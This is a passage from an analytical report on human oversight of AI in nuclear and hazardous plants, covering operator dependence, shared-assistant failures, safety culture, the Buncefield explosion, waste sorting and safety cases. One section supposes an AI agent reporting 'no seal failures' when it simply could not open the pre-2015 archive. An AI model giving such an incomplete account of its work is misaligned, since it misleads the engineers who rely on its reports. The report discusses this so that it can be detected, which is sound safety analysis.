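| Perrow | Hidden connections and lack of slack | Does the wide-open valve take cooling water from another unit, and how fast would that unit heat up? |
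| Leveson | Who enforces each safety limit, and what feedback they get | Who has to act on a blocked pipe, and does any instrument tell them about it? |
| Adelard | Weaknesses anywhere from training data to daily use | Did the AI's training include blocked pipes, and did anybody tell the operators if it did not? |

Perrow and Leveson disagree about how much analysis can achieve. Perrow held that designers cannot find the dangerous interactions in advance. If he is right, the owner of a very hazardous plant should simplify or close it. Leveson thinks engineers can find many of these interactions by asking systematically how each control action could be unsafe. Perrow's claim is hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, and a long record without accidents does not refute it. Leveson's method is more useful to a company deciding what to change, but it can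 only find connections between things the analyst has put in the diagram.

Hollnagel and Woods's approach suits a plant that is already running, where an analyst can watch how crews use the AI. Adelard's approach is the broadest but the least developed, because it lists the elements of the system and leaves each company to work out how those elements affect one another. Analysts can combine the approaches, and Adelard recommends examining a system from several viewpoints, including control diagrams like Leveson's.

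### Diagnosing an AI from its symptoms

An AI usually has no complete specification, so people may not be able to say whether odd behaviour is an error. Adelard's chapters on human supervision and AI pathologies address this problem by borrowing the language of medicine. A pathology is an unwanted kind of behaviour, such as making things up. Its causes lie in the data, the algorithm or the software, and a supervisor has to work back from any symptoms that people can observe.

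Someone who sees only one case at a time may be unable to tell that an AI has learned the wrong cue. Adelard mentions medical software that might learn to recognise the name of a hospital printed on its X-ray images, because most of the positive examples came from there. Software that inspects welds could similarly associate cracks with the X-ray machine that supplied most of the cracked examples. It would then report too many cracks from that machine and too few from the others. An inspector looking at one image would see nothing strange, and the pattern would appear only when somebody compared hundreds of results.

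Some pathologies have no visible symptoms because the output is wrong but plausible. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion report, rates the risk one step higher when an AI's failures could affect a safety function and neither people nor conventional monitors can detect them. It says a company cannot assume that an operator will intervene in such cases.

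An operator may also make the opposite mistake and stop an AI halfway through a good plan because its early steps look like a malfunction. This could leave the plant worse off than if either had acted alone.

Adelard breaks the handling of an AI error into steps. Somebody suspects a problem and tells a person who can investigate. Somebody then confirms the error, explains it, stops it from doing more harm, and changes the system so that it does not recur. Different people may take these steps, so information can get lost between them. For example, an operator may suspect the AI at night when the only engineer who can investigate it works days. A company can use the steps to find such gaps. The night crew may have to stop the harm long before anyone can explain the error, so they need authority to do so on suspicion alone.

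Adelard suggests analysing hazards with adapted guidewords, which are prompts such as "more" and "less". Chemical engineers already use them to ask what would happen if a pipe carried more or less than intended. An analyst could similarly ask what would happen if an operator trusted the AI more or less than intended. But the approach needs a good catalogue of AI pathologies, which Adelard lists among the research still to do.

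### People and AI that change each other

A joint system can become less safe even when every part works as designed. This can happen as people and AI adapt to each other.

An AI's performance can get worse even if the AI never changes, because people change how they run the plant around it. Suppose the AI holds a tank's temperature so steady that managers raise the feed rate by 5 per cent a year. After three years the feed rate is almost 16 per cent higher, and the AI is working in conditions that were rare or absent in its training data. Nobody took a large risk, and the temperature stayed normal after every increase. The operators trust the AI because of its record under easier conditions.

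Retraining an advisory AI can make it and the operators more likely to miss the same faults. Suppose a company retrains the AI every year on the settings that operators chose. As operators accept more of its suggestions, the AI learns more from its own output. The rate of agreement might rise from 90 to 99 per cent because the AI has improved or because the operators have stopped judging its suggestions, and a manager could mistake the second for the first. If dependence went from moderate to high as a result, the share of faults that both miss would rise from 0.4 to 1 per cent, with no change in how either performed when tested alone.

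Adelard thinks it is probably infeasible in most cases to assure the safety of an AI that keeps learning while in use, and mostly assumes that training ends before the AI goes into service. Yearly retraining is easier to manage because the company can test each new version, but the AI still learns from decisions that its own suggestions influenced. To prevent this, operators would have to make some decisions without seeing the AI's suggestion. The company could use those decisions as training data and to check whether the operators and the AI still reach their answers independently.

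### One assistant in many plants

When many plants use the same AI assistant, as US nuclear stations have begun to do with NIVA, one mistake can affect all of them. In 2024, the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) warned that an AI used across several reactor sites could lead to a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several systems that people had assumed were independent.

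The average number of wrong answers does not reflect this risk. Suppose operators at 50 plants each ask an AI assistant about the same type of valve, and the chance of a wrong answer is 1 per cent. The average number of plants given a wrong answer is 0.5, whether they use 50 unrelated assistants or share one. But the chance that ten or more plants get a wrong answer at once is less than one in ten billion with unrelated assistants, while a shared assistant that gives everyone the same answer has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong at all 50.

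If the same assistant gives 50 plants the same wrong answer, and an engineer at each plant catches such errors 80 per cent of the time, about ten plants would still act on it. But about 40 engineers would have noticed the error, and the first to do so could warn the rest. A shared error is therefore easier to discover than 50 separate ones, and the supplier can correct it everywhere at once. This advantage depends on plants reporting errors to each other quickly and on engineers checking independently. If they all check against a summary that the same assistant wrote, they may all miss the error.

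According to Adelard, changing an AI's training data can introduce new errors that seem unrelated to the change. An update that corrects one error at every plant could therefore introduce another at all of them. Supplying the new version to a few plants first would limit the damage.

Another option is to use different AIs. Adelard notes that suppliers can create some variety by training copies on different parts of the data, but nobody can predict how much the copies will differ, and each would need its own tests. The copies would still share any mistake in the requirements. Even AIs from different developers may make similar errors. Vaccaro and colleagues raise this possibility about the AI agents that audited their review. Two assistants that learned from the same out-of-date manual will agree, and an engineer might take their agreement as confirmation.

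### Fewer maintenance jobs, more demands on the reactor

The regulators' turbine example shows how problems can spread from a part of the plant that seems to have little to do with safety. The AI proposes dropping several maintenance jobs, and an engineer approves because each job has rarely uncovered a defect. A few years later, worn sensors and valves begin to cause false turbine shutdowns. The turbine's protection system responds as designed to a bad signal, and the reactor's protection system responds as designed when the turbine stops.

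Suppose false turbine shutdowns rise from 0.5 to 0.8 a year, each requires the reactor protection system to act, and that system fails once in 10,000 demands. The system would then fail after a false shutdown about once in 12,500 years, up from once in 20,000. The risk from this source would rise by 60 per cent, although the protection system is as reliable as before.

Staff at one plant could take many years to notice the increase in shutdowns, because a record of one shutdown in two years looks much like a record of two. The increase would be much clearer across a group of 20 similar reactors, which would have about 32 shutdowns in two years instead of 20. Even then, somebody has to connect the shutdowns with maintenance decisions made years earlier. If the company judges the AI by maintenance costs, the AI will appear to be doing well throughout.

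Perrow would treat this as an unplanned interaction. Leveson's account suggests making someone responsible for limiting the demands on reactor protection and giving them the information to do it. The company could set a maximum rate of false turbine shutdowns and count them when it assesses the AI. It could also send the results to the engineers who approve the AI's proposals, because they would otherwise have no reason to think about the reactor.

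Adelard notes that frequent failures or false alarms from an AI with no safety function can similarly burden operators and other plant systems. For example, a crew that keeps responding to false alarms from a maintenance assistant has less attention for the reactor.

### Relying on the AI's account of itself

People who supervise an AI often learn what it did from its own report. This matters most for AI agents, which carry out a series of steps, such as searching records, comparing them and drafting a repair plan. An engineer who receives the plan did not watch those steps.

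Suppose an agent reviewing a cooling pump's history cannot open the archive from before 2015, and reports that it found no seal failures before that year. The statement is true, but the engineer takes it to mean that there were none. An engineer can check a false statement against the records, but nothing in this report shows that the agent was unable to read the archive. Adelard notes that missing information can be much harder to identify than incorrect information. A company could instruct the agent to report anything that blocked its work, and test this by deliberately closing an archive.

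Asking the AI how sure it is, or why it reached a conclusion, does not adequately replace checking. Adelard says that nobody should treat an AI's confidence value as a probability, and that current AI cannot meaningfully explain why it produced a particular output. Some models write out their reasoning as they work, but Adelard leaves open whether this explains their decisions or only provides a record to follow.

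If the operator's only evidence about the AI comes from the AI, dependence between the two checks could be close to complete. The panel light at Three Mile Island misled operators in a similar way because it showed the command to the relief valve, not the valve's position. An AI's statement that it has closed a valve or searched an archive also needs separate evidence. For a valve, that means a sensor on the valve. For a search, ordinary software can log every file the AI tried to open and show the engineer which ones it couldn't open.

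## A safety and environmental culture in which people challenge AI

A sensor on a valve, or a log of the files an AI could not open, can show a person that the AI is wrong. The fourth of the five conditions for a real backup is that people are willing and permitted to say so and act on it. Whether they are depends partly on their character, but probably more on what happened to the last few people who objected.

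The group in the 2023 sandbox wanted nuclear plants that use AI to have a "challenging" culture, in which people question decisions about safety and the environment, whoever or whatever made them, and their managers expect them to. The idea builds on the older concept of safety culture.

### From Chernobyl to a definition

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the IAEA, introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on that year's reactor explosion at Chernobyl. Others began using the term without agreeing on what it meant. The group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make nuclear safety an overriding priority and give safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance". The definition covers a board's budget as well as an operator's habits. The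 group expected companies to say they already did all this, so it added a long list of questions they could use to check.

In 1986 the group mainly blamed the Chernobyl operators for breaking rules. The IAEA's update, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), drew on new information and put more of the blame on the reactor's design. Some of the actions for which the first report blamed the operators had not been against the rules. The update, as quoted in *Much ado about safety culture* (2006), traced the accident to a deficient safety culture in all the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated nuclear power.

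Safety culture is easy to confuse with compliance, or following the rules. Operators can follow every rule and still be in danger if the rules leave out the main hazard. Compliance can also draw attention away from the plant. Liversedge's *A new path for nuclear?* quotes an anonymous worker whose documents go through three tiers of internal checking before they reach the regulator, and come back if a comma is out of place.

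Culture also differs from morale, which is how content people are at work. A happy crew may avoid awkward questions for fear of spoiling the mood. Safety climate is how staff see safety at their workplace at a given moment, and it is what questionnaires measure. Climate can change in a week, for instance after an accident at a nearby plant, while a cultural habit such as leaving small faults unreported can last for years. *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety* notes that writers often use "climate" and "culture" interchangeably.

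The 1991 report says individuals should have a "questioning attitude" and lists eleven questions to ask themselves before a task, such as "What can go wrong?" and "Do I need any assistance?" Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, described one way people stop asking such questions. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers and managers had seen damage to the booster rockets' seals on earlier flights. Nothing worse had followed, so they came to treat the damage as acceptable, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. Each uneventful flight made the next launch easier to approve, although it did not show that the seals were safe.

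A challenging culture requires more than a questioning attitude, because none of the eleven questions is about whether the instruction itself is right. In a challenging culture, people ask whoever gave the instruction whether it is right, and that person has to answer or reconsider. They also question software, and they raise concerns about the environment, which the 1991 definition leaves out.

Challenging AI is compatible with a culture of trust if people trust their colleagues to take an objection well but don't trust the AI's output until they have a reason to. World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* reports that the IAEA's newer model treats a high level of trust as a major sign of a healthy culture, whereas the ONR and Environment Agency report says that users should at first approach AI in a "spirit of distrust".

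### Do culture surveys predict accidents?

Companies would like to use surveys to detect safety problems before an accident happens. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* describes a common questionnaire that covers seven areas, including how much priority managers give to safety, how fairly they treat people, and how readily workers accept risk.

Some evidence links safety culture and climate to safety performance. *Determinants of Safety Climate in Industrial Settings*, a 2026 review, reports that a good climate goes with fewer accidents. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) cite five studies as evidence that safety performance improves as culture does. One of the five is *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014), a study of American nuclear power plants.

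Other results are less encouraging. In *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory tried a special safety culture scale at a nuclear plant, but it did not distinguish between groups of staff that they would have expected to differ. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* found that climate affected accident risk only indirectly, through stress. If that is right, a campaign that improved survey scores but left people just as overworked might prevent few accidents.

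A correlation between culture and accidents is also hard to interpret. Staff at a plant with few incidents will naturally rate its safety highly, so the good record may cause the good score. People in a poor safety climate also report fewer of their accidents, which distorts the figures. Suppose staff at one plant report 90 per cent of its 20 incidents, while staff at another report 40 per cent of its 40. The second plant has twice as many incidents but appears slightly safer, with 16 on record against 18.

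Major accidents are too rare to test whether safety culture surveys predict them. If each reactor had a serious accident on average once in 10,000 years of operation, the chance of any such accident among the 94 American reactors over 20 years would be about one in six. Researchers therefore have to compare survey scores with lesser events, such as injuries and unplanned shutdowns, but a plant can do well on these and still neglect its worst hazards. This means a high survey score is little reassurance, though a low one is still a good reason to look more closely at the plant.

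Critics also say that the concept explains too much. Schein (2014), in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, complains that each group has defined it to suit its own goals. A more serious problem is that investigators can infer a bad culture from an accident and then use the culture to explain the accident, so that no accident could count against the explanation. To avoid this circular reasoning, a company has to decide in advance which behaviour to look for, such as whether staff log the faults they know about, and check for it whether or not anything has gone wrong.

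### A gauge that stuck fourteen times

Buncefield is a fuel depot at Hemel Hempstead, north-west of London. Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from one of its tanks and exploded. The fire burned for five days and more than 40 people were injured, though nobody died. In 2011, after the criminal trials, the Competent Authority (HSE and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulate major hazards in England) set out the causes in *Buncefield*. The report is unusually clear about who knew what.

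Tank 912 had a gauge that showed the petrol level on a screen and sounded alarms as the tank filled. It also had an independent switch, set higher, that would shut the incoming pipelines if everything else failed. A delivery began on Saturday evening. At 3.05 a.m. the gauge stuck, so the screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling, and the alarms supervisors relied on to know when to act stayed silent. The switch did not work either, and by 5.37 petrol was pouring from the roof. Tanker drivers and members of the public saw the vapour cloud and alerted staff. Somebody pressed the fire alarm at 6.01, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

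The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times they called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Nobody found out why it kept sticking. The site had an electronic defect log, but supervisors did not use it properly, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge had failed.

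The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. Its maker, TAV Engineering, did not make this clear, and Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering. They left it off, so the lever could drop and disable the switch.

Some invented figures show why the staff's experience misled them. Suppose the gauge sticks weekly, and one time in 50 the tank is nearly full and nobody notices. The switch then has to act about once a year. If a working switch fails one time in 100, the tank overflows about once a century, compared with about once a year if the switch is dead. For the first few months, staff in the control room would see no difference. The fourteen harmless faults were evidence only that the tank had not been nearly full at the time, so the staff could not conclude that a sticking gauge was harmless.

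The Competent Authority describes a culture in which keeping the process running came first. These are the points at which a challenge might have broken the chain:

| What happened | A challenge that could have helped | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Motherwell fitted the switch without its padlock | "What is the padlock for?" | The switch would have stopped the delivery |
| The gauge stuck about once a week | "What if it sticks when the tank is nearly full?" | Repair, or no filling without a second reading |
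| A supervisor asked for a back-up switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable | Somebody did challenge; a manager had to respond | A second switch, or at least an inspection of the first |
| The level on the screen stayed constant for two and a half hours during a delivery | "Why isn't it rising?" | Time to telephone and have the pipeline shut |
| Staff saw leaks in the wall meant to contain spills, and nobody repaired them | "What would this hold in a fire?" | Less pollution |

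The supervisor's request shows that willingness to speak is not enough. Tank 912 still had only one switch on the night of the explosion.

There were limits to what challenge could have achieved in the control room. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes 84 hours in a week. They could fully view only one tank at a time and had no direct reading of the flow in two of the three pipelines. Shortly before the explosion, the flow into the tank rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. Questioning the switch might not have helped either unless somebody asked what state the test left it in, because staff tested it periodically and could truthfully have answered that it had passed.

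After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping. The pin would have kept the switch working however poor the site's culture was. If a cheap design change removes a hazard, a company should make it before trying to change how people behave.

### If the gauge had been an AI

An AI that estimated the level from several sources might have prevented the accident, because it could have compared the gauge with the pipeline flow and raised an alarm within minutes. This comparison doesn't require AI, and the depot may already have had a system that could make it. The Competent Authority states that later versions of the gauge system could warn of such a mismatch. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that the installed system already had such a function, but that staff had not set it up correctly for Tank 912 that night. If so, a more advanced system could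 also have failed because it was set up incorrectly.

An AI could also have hidden the fault. A stuck gauge shows a flat line, which an attentive person can recognise. An AI that filled gaps in its data might have shown the tank filling smoothly at 550 cubic metres an hour after the true rate had risen to 900, and nothing on the screen would have looked odd. The error would have grown by 350 cubic metres an hour, almost 6 per cent of the tank's capacity.

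The gauge also failed so often that everyone knew it was unreliable. An AI that failed once a year would give far less warning. Its users would have no reason to ask for a back-up, and the supplier could answer a complaint by pointing out that the system met its accuracy target.

Normalisation of deviance would also look different with AI, because an engineer who gets a strange answer from an AI assistant can rephrase the question until the answer looks sensible. This is much like freeing a stuck gauge and carrying on, and it leaves no record of the fault.

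### The argument that AI weakens challenge

The argument has four premises:

1. Objecting to a system that is usually right is costly.
2. People cannot question the system's reasons as they would a colleague's.
3. Fewer people see the raw data once AI has taken over the work of reading it.
4. If things go wrong, blame falls on the person who overrode the AI.

It concludes that people will object less often, including when the AI is wrong.

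People can easily misjudge the cost of objecting to an AI. Suppose that stopping it needlessly costs £10,000 in lost production, and stopping it when it is wrong saves £500,000. An operator who is right only one time in ten still saves the company £5 million for every £900,000 lost to needless stops. The company gains as long as the operator is right more than about 2 per cent of the time. But the operator is embarrassed nine times for each success, and the success may go unnoticed because the accident it prevented did not happen.

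The second premise is true of most current systems, as the three nuclear regulators said in 2024, but it is not unique to AI. In Liversedge's article, an occupational hygiene consultant at Hinkley Point C, a nuclear station under construction in England, describes asking why the concrete had to be so smooth. The team then spends weeks looking for the reasoning behind a specification some 30 years old whose author has long gone. People find it hard to challenge a rule, whatever its source, when they don't know the reasons for it. AI could make this problem worse by producing unexplained instructions faster than anyone can investigate them.

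Losing people who see the raw data may matter most. If four people read a set of measurements and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of spotting a problem, the chance that at least one spots it is 76 per cent. If only one person reads them, the chance falls to 30 per cent. At Buncefield, the people who raised the alarm were looking at the depot itself, not at a screen. An AI that replaces routine readings on the plant may remove observers nobody had considered part of the safety system.

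The premise about blame depends on how a company handles its records. If people have to justify overruling an AI, as the sandbox group thought they might, but never have to justify agreeing with it, agreeing is safer for them even when it is more dangerous for the plant. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC add that once a machine makes decisions, people may or may not be responsible for its behaviour. People who are unsure whether they are responsible will probably protect themselves.

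There is little evidence for the conclusion. The Yokkaichi operators questioned the AI's odd moves when it was new and have since grown comfortable with it. This fits the argument, but they may also have grown comfortable because the AI performed well. The West Point cadets and members of the public were more willing to reject good advice than to follow bad advice, but rejecting it did not stop a production line or annoy a manager, so the experiment left out the consequences on which the argument relies. The argument is plausible enough for companies to act on, especially as they can change the arrangements described in three of its premises.

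### The case that AI strengthens challenge

People found it hard to object long before AI, mainly because they had to contradict someone senior. An AI assistant has no rank and doesn't hold grudges, so a junior engineer who doubts a superior's repair plan can ask it what might go wrong and bring a list of specific concerns to the meeting. If the assistant's answer independently includes the same doubt, the engineer has some support for raising it.

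AI can also bring up past problems that an organisation has forgotten. At Buncefield each shift dealt with the sticking gauge and moved on, and the handover form recorded only the situation at the end of a shift. A tool like NIVA, which searches records of past problems by meaning, could have gathered the entries about the gauge and shown that it was failing weekly. It could not have found faults that nobody recorded. For these, the ONR and Environment Agency report suggests using AI to monitor data from existing equipment for early signs of failure. A program that looked for flat gauge readings during deliveries would not have depended on the supervisors' log.

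The main risk is that people will treat the AI's failure to find a problem as proof that there isn't one. "The assistant found no similar events" could end a discussion that ought to continue, and a manager could use the phrase to dismiss the one person who had seen the problem. A second opinion is also worth little if it comes from the AI that made the original recommendation.

Nobody seems to have measured whether plant staff raise more concerns when they have such a tool. The effect probably depends on whether the AI makes the decision, which leaves a person with the burden of objecting, or looks for faults in a plan people have made, which gives the plant a critic. An operating company can choose the second arrangement for most desk work, but not for controlling valves that move continuously.

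### What a company can do

**Phased introduction.** The ONR and Environment Agency report recommends starting with AI that only advises, on systems that do not affect safety or the environment, and giving it more authority as experience grows. Yokkaichi went through similar stages, but there is no comparison with a plant that skipped them. Collecting enough experience takes a long time, because a company needs about 300 uses without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that an AI fails less than once in 100 uses, and about 3,000 to show that it fails less than once in 1,000. Phasing can become a normalisation of deviance if each month without a problem leads automatically to the next stage. The company should write down beforehand what record the AI needs to move up a stage and what would send it back.

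The same report suggests that somebody should represent the AI's output on engineering panels. This person would know what data the AI was trained on, what that data did not cover and how the AI has failed before, so the panel could question them. This directly addresses the problem of hidden reasons, but the report describes no trial of the idea. The representative could easily become an advocate for the AI, particularly if their department bought the software, so it would be better to choose someone who loses nothing if the panel rejects the AI's advice.

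**Protected overrides.** An operator who stops an AI in good faith should face no penalty, even if the AI was right. The same protection should cover anyone who stops work because of the AI's advice. *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* describes a model from nuclear regulation, the NRC's "safety conscious work environment", where employees can raise concerns with managers or the regulator without fear of retaliation. Protection need not extend to gross negligence or repeated failings. The 1991 IAEA report accepts discipline in those cases, but warns against punishing people in ways that lead them to hide errors.

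Two further rules would help. If the company asks people for a reason when they override the AI, it should sometimes ask for one when they agree, so that agreeing is no longer easier than overriding. A named manager should also have to answer each objection by a set date, which the supervisor at Buncefield needed more than permission to speak.

**Reporting AI errors and near misses.** A near miss is an error that somebody caught or that happened to do no harm. Reports of near misses would show a company where its AI is weak, but if managers want the number of reports to fall, staff will soon report fewer of the errors they notice. A better measure is the share of noticed errors that staff report. If an independent check of a month's output finds 20 errors that staff had noticed, and they reported five, the reporting rate is 25 per cent. This measure also tests the culture more directly than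 a questionnaire, because it records what people did.

**Independent monitors.** A simple device that stops the plant when a limit is passed works without anyone needing courage, so it is the most dependable of these measures. Buncefield had such a device, a switch, but it failed because nobody understood it. The Competent Authority found that the site relied more on the switch because of doubts about the gauge, and more on the gauge because the switch was unreliable. A company that adds a monitor to an AI has to inspect the monitor as carefully as if there were no AI, and should not treat it as a reason to stop questioning the AI.

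**In-house expertise.** Regulators call a company an "intelligent customer" if it knows enough to judge what its suppliers sell it. Hertfordshire Oil Storage, the company responsible for the Buncefield site, was not one. It had a board but no employees, and left the daily running of the site to Total, the oil company. The site relied on Motherwell, which relied on TAV, and neither Motherwell nor the site learned that the high-level switch needed its padlock to work.

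AI suppliers could leave similar gaps. ONR says that the skills to judge AI are scarce in the nuclear sector, and that suppliers' claims to intellectual property may make evidence about performance harder to get. A company can ask for that evidence before it signs the contract, when it has the most leverage. It should also ask what has to be in place for the system to work, and what its staff would see if any of it were missing, since that second question would have exposed the missing padlock.

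**Feeding findings about culture into design.** CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC propose that a company should use what it learns about its safety culture to change the AI, up to returning a task to people. If interviews showed that the night shift never overrode the AI because nobody senior was there to support them, the company could limit the AI to making recommendations at night. The idea is sensible but has no track record. A literature review for the NRC called for more attention to how organisations create and strengthen a safety culture, so even the conventional methods are based on limited knowledge.

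There is no good evidence for any of these measures from plants that use AI. Independent monitors and protected overrides should come first, because monitors don't depend on anyone's courage and overrides require little more than a change of rules. Phased introduction is worth the delay wherever a company can measure the AI's errors. The case for a representative on panels is the most speculative.

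### Pollution and waste

A company can protect its workers well and still damage the environment. Pollution often sets off no alarm in the control room, may take years to appear, and harms people who are not at the company's meetings, so someone inside the company has to raise concerns on their behalf.

The bunds around Buncefield's petrol tanks, walls meant to hold any spill, leaked at their joints and where pipes passed through. Fuel, water and firefighting foam ran off the site and into drains that led straight into the ground, including some the companies had not known about. Benzene, xylene and PFOS, a chemical in the foam, reached the chalk aquifer below, which supplies drinking water. The Competent Authority reported in 2011 that drinking water had not been affected but that pollution remained possible in the long term. Three companies paid a total of £1.2 million in fines for the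 pollution alone.

Staff had seen leaks in one bund before the accident, but the site did not treat them as near misses or look for their cause. Its safety report stated that the bunds met industry codes, but a review of their design would have shown that they did not. Challenging that claim required only someone willing to check the report against the bund walls, not a split-second judgement. An AI that drafted such a report from earlier documents could repeat the claim without anyone inspecting the bunds.

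Protecting people can also conflict with protecting the environment. Large volumes of water and foam put out the fire but carried the pollution away. The Competent Authority advises companies to work out in advance when it would be better to let a fire burn under control. An AI that advised on emergencies would need that choice in its instructions, since nobody will have time to debate it during a fire.

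In nuclear work, the most common environmental risk from AI may be that waste is put in the wrong category. One case in ONR's 2026 sandbox involved separating intermediate-level waste from low-level waste, which is less radioactive and needs less protection. At present, people pick out certain items by eye and check them with a gamma radiation detector, and ONR reports that no items have been sent to the wrong place. The proposed AI would take over the visual search to speed up the work. It currently finds about 80 per cent of the items.

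If a batch of 1,000 items contains 50 that people would have picked out, the AI misses ten of them. In the proposal, a gamma detector checks the items that the AI identifies, so it would catch a harmless item picked out by mistake. It could catch the ten missed items only if it also scanned the rest of the batch. If it did so and caught 95 per cent of them, it would let through an average of one item in every two batches. The detector would make a good second check because it measures radiation, while the AI identifies items by shape.

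The two possible mistakes affect different people. When a low-level item goes to the intermediate-level store, the company pays for expensive space it didn't need. An intermediate-level item in a low-level site may expose neighbours or later generations to radiation. A company that sets the AI to balance only its own costs will accept too many mistakes of the second kind. Potential savings add to the pressure, because the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which owns Britain's old nuclear sites, puts the potential value of automatic sorting at more than £400 million. ONR suggests that operators start with strict controls, count both kinds of mistake, and relax the controls only where the results show that they are unnecessary.

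Monitoring the amount of waste can reveal problems that safety systems miss. The ONR and Environment Agency report gives the example of an AI that produces more waste, or more radioactive waste, than expected. A robot in a glovebox might stay within every limit on force and speed but ruin so many tools and gloves that it produces 30 per cent more waste than the technicians did. Weighing the waste each week would show the increase.

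Total volume, however, does not show whether waste has been put in the wrong category. In the sorting example, the total stays at 1,000 items while the number classed as intermediate-level falls from 50 to 40. The company would see a 20 per cent drop in its most expensive waste and might congratulate the team. It therefore needs separate figures for each category, occasional measurements of what went into the low-level stream, and someone whose job is to question apparent improvements.

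## Human oversight in law and in the safety case

An operating company that tells a regulator its AI is under human oversight is making a claim about how people will perform. It has to prove that claim, just as it has to prove that a pump will start. Assigning someone to question the AI's results does not show that they will find its errors. Like a claim about operators' skill, the claim must be specific enough to test, for example, "If the assistant identifies the wrong steam generator as faulty, the shift crew will discover the error within 20 minutes at least nine times in ten."

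Faas and colleagues cite Sterz and others, who argue that overseers are effective only if they have four things: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (for instance, they are not exhausted), and the intention to do the job properly. These largely match the five conditions for a real backup, but they do not include time as a separate condition, and in a plant an overseer who meets all four can still act too late.

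### Approving, supervising and answering for the outcome

People use "oversight" for three different arrangements:

- **Approval:** the AI proposes an action, and nothing happens until a person agrees.
- **Supervision:** the AI acts by itself, and a person can stop it or reverse what it did.
- **Accountability:** a person or company answers for the outcome, whether or not anyone saw it coming.

Approval gives people the most control, but it becomes impossible when the AI acts too often. If the AI at the Kawasaki refinery moved each of its 13 valves once a minute, an operator would have to approve a movement every 4.6 seconds. The company can only have operators supervise the AI there, so it must show that they would notice a bad pattern of movements and could take over in time.

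ONR (2024) holds in its AI policy that legal accountability on a nuclear site stays with the operating company, even if a supplier takes on some of the governance. This accountability gives the company a reason to take care beforehand, but it does not stop an AI that is already going wrong. A company can therefore say truthfully that people remain responsible for its AI even when nobody can intervene.

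### How a safety case credits a person

Safety cases have long relied on human actions, and engineers have a settled way of justifying them. Suppose a tube leaks in one of a reactor's steam generators, and the crew has to isolate that steam generator before it releases too much radioactivity. The figures here are invented:

| Part of the argument | What the company shows |
|---|---|
| Task | The crew notices the alarm, identifies the leaking steam generator and closes its valves |
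| Time available | 60 minutes, of which the half-hour convention leaves 30 for the crew |
| Time needed | 22 minutes for the slowest crew in simulator trials |
| Error probability | A published rate of 1 in 100 for similar tasks, doubled for stress, gives 2 in 100 |
| Evidence from trials | 20 simulator runs without a failure |

If such a leak happens once in 50 years, the crew will fail to isolate it about once in 2,500 years. The company then has to show that this is rare enough, given the plant's other protection.

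The trials are weak evidence for the figure of 2 per cent, because twenty runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14 per cent. The figure depends mostly on the published rate. The runs are still useful because they test the timing and reveal steps that confuse people.

AI weakens each part of this argument. The crew's task grows because they have to diagnose the AI as well as the plant, a role Adelard calls "intelligent supervisors". The published error rates come mainly from people using conventional instruments, not from people contradicting an assistant that is usually right. Trials also go out of date when the supplier updates the AI, or when crews who were wary of it in the first month come to trust it.

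### Assuming that the AI fails

The company would also like to state how often the AI will be wrong, but regulators know of no accepted way to work this out. The 2023 sandbox group thought that giving an AI reliability figures could even encourage the wrong behaviour. According to ONR and the Environment Agency, earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level, the standard grade for the reliability of protective equipment, had failed. The group advised assuming failure wherever the consequences are significant, until better methods exist.

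The safety case, like the crew's drills, has to cover the assistant being wrong as well as being switched off. If the assistant confidently names the wrong steam generator, the crew may do much worse than it would have alone.

Suppose the crew fails in 2 per cent of leaks without the assistant, 1 per cent when the assistant is right and 30 per cent when it is wrong. A new procedure then requires the crew to check the assistant's answer against the radiation monitors on the steam lines, which they would use if they had no assistant. This cuts the failure rate when the assistant is wrong from 30 per cent to 3 per cent.

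| How often the assistant is wrong | Crew fails, no confirmation | Crew fails, with confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 2% | 2% |
| 1% of leaks | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 10% of leaks | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| Every leak, as the sandbox group would assume | 30% | 3% |

Without confirmation, the assistant makes the plant safer only if it is wrong in fewer than about 3.4 per cent of leaks, and nobody can establish whether it is. With confirmation, it helps unless it is wrong more than half the time, so the company no longer needs to know its error rate precisely. The company still needs good evidence for the 3 per cent figure, and can get some by giving crews wrong advice on a simulator.

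The table also shows how the sandbox group's assumption could lead a company to reject a useful AI. An assistant that was wrong in 1 per cent of leaks would make the plant safer even without confirmation, but a company that had to assume it was always wrong would reject it. The assumption is still right for deciding what the rest of the plant must withstand, because a safety case should not rely on an unproven error rate. When deciding whether to use the AI, the company can also consider its benefits. ONR says that risk assessments should compare an AI's benefits and risks with those of the alternatives over the system's whole life.

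ONR has become a little more hopeful about proving such systems safe. In 2026 it reported that research had found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but it also saw signs that good system design might make an adequate safety case possible in some applications.

### Six questions for one assistant

The 2024 paper by the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC lists six matters to settle when a person and an AI share a task. The regulators offer them as considerations, not requirements, and do not say what a good answer would be. The checklist below gives possible answers for an assistant that diagnoses coolant leaks and opens the matching emergency procedure on the crew's screens.

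| Question | A good answer | The company fails if |
|---|---|---|
| What must the crew know about the system? | Which instruments it reads, and which kinds of leak its training left out | Only the supplier knows |
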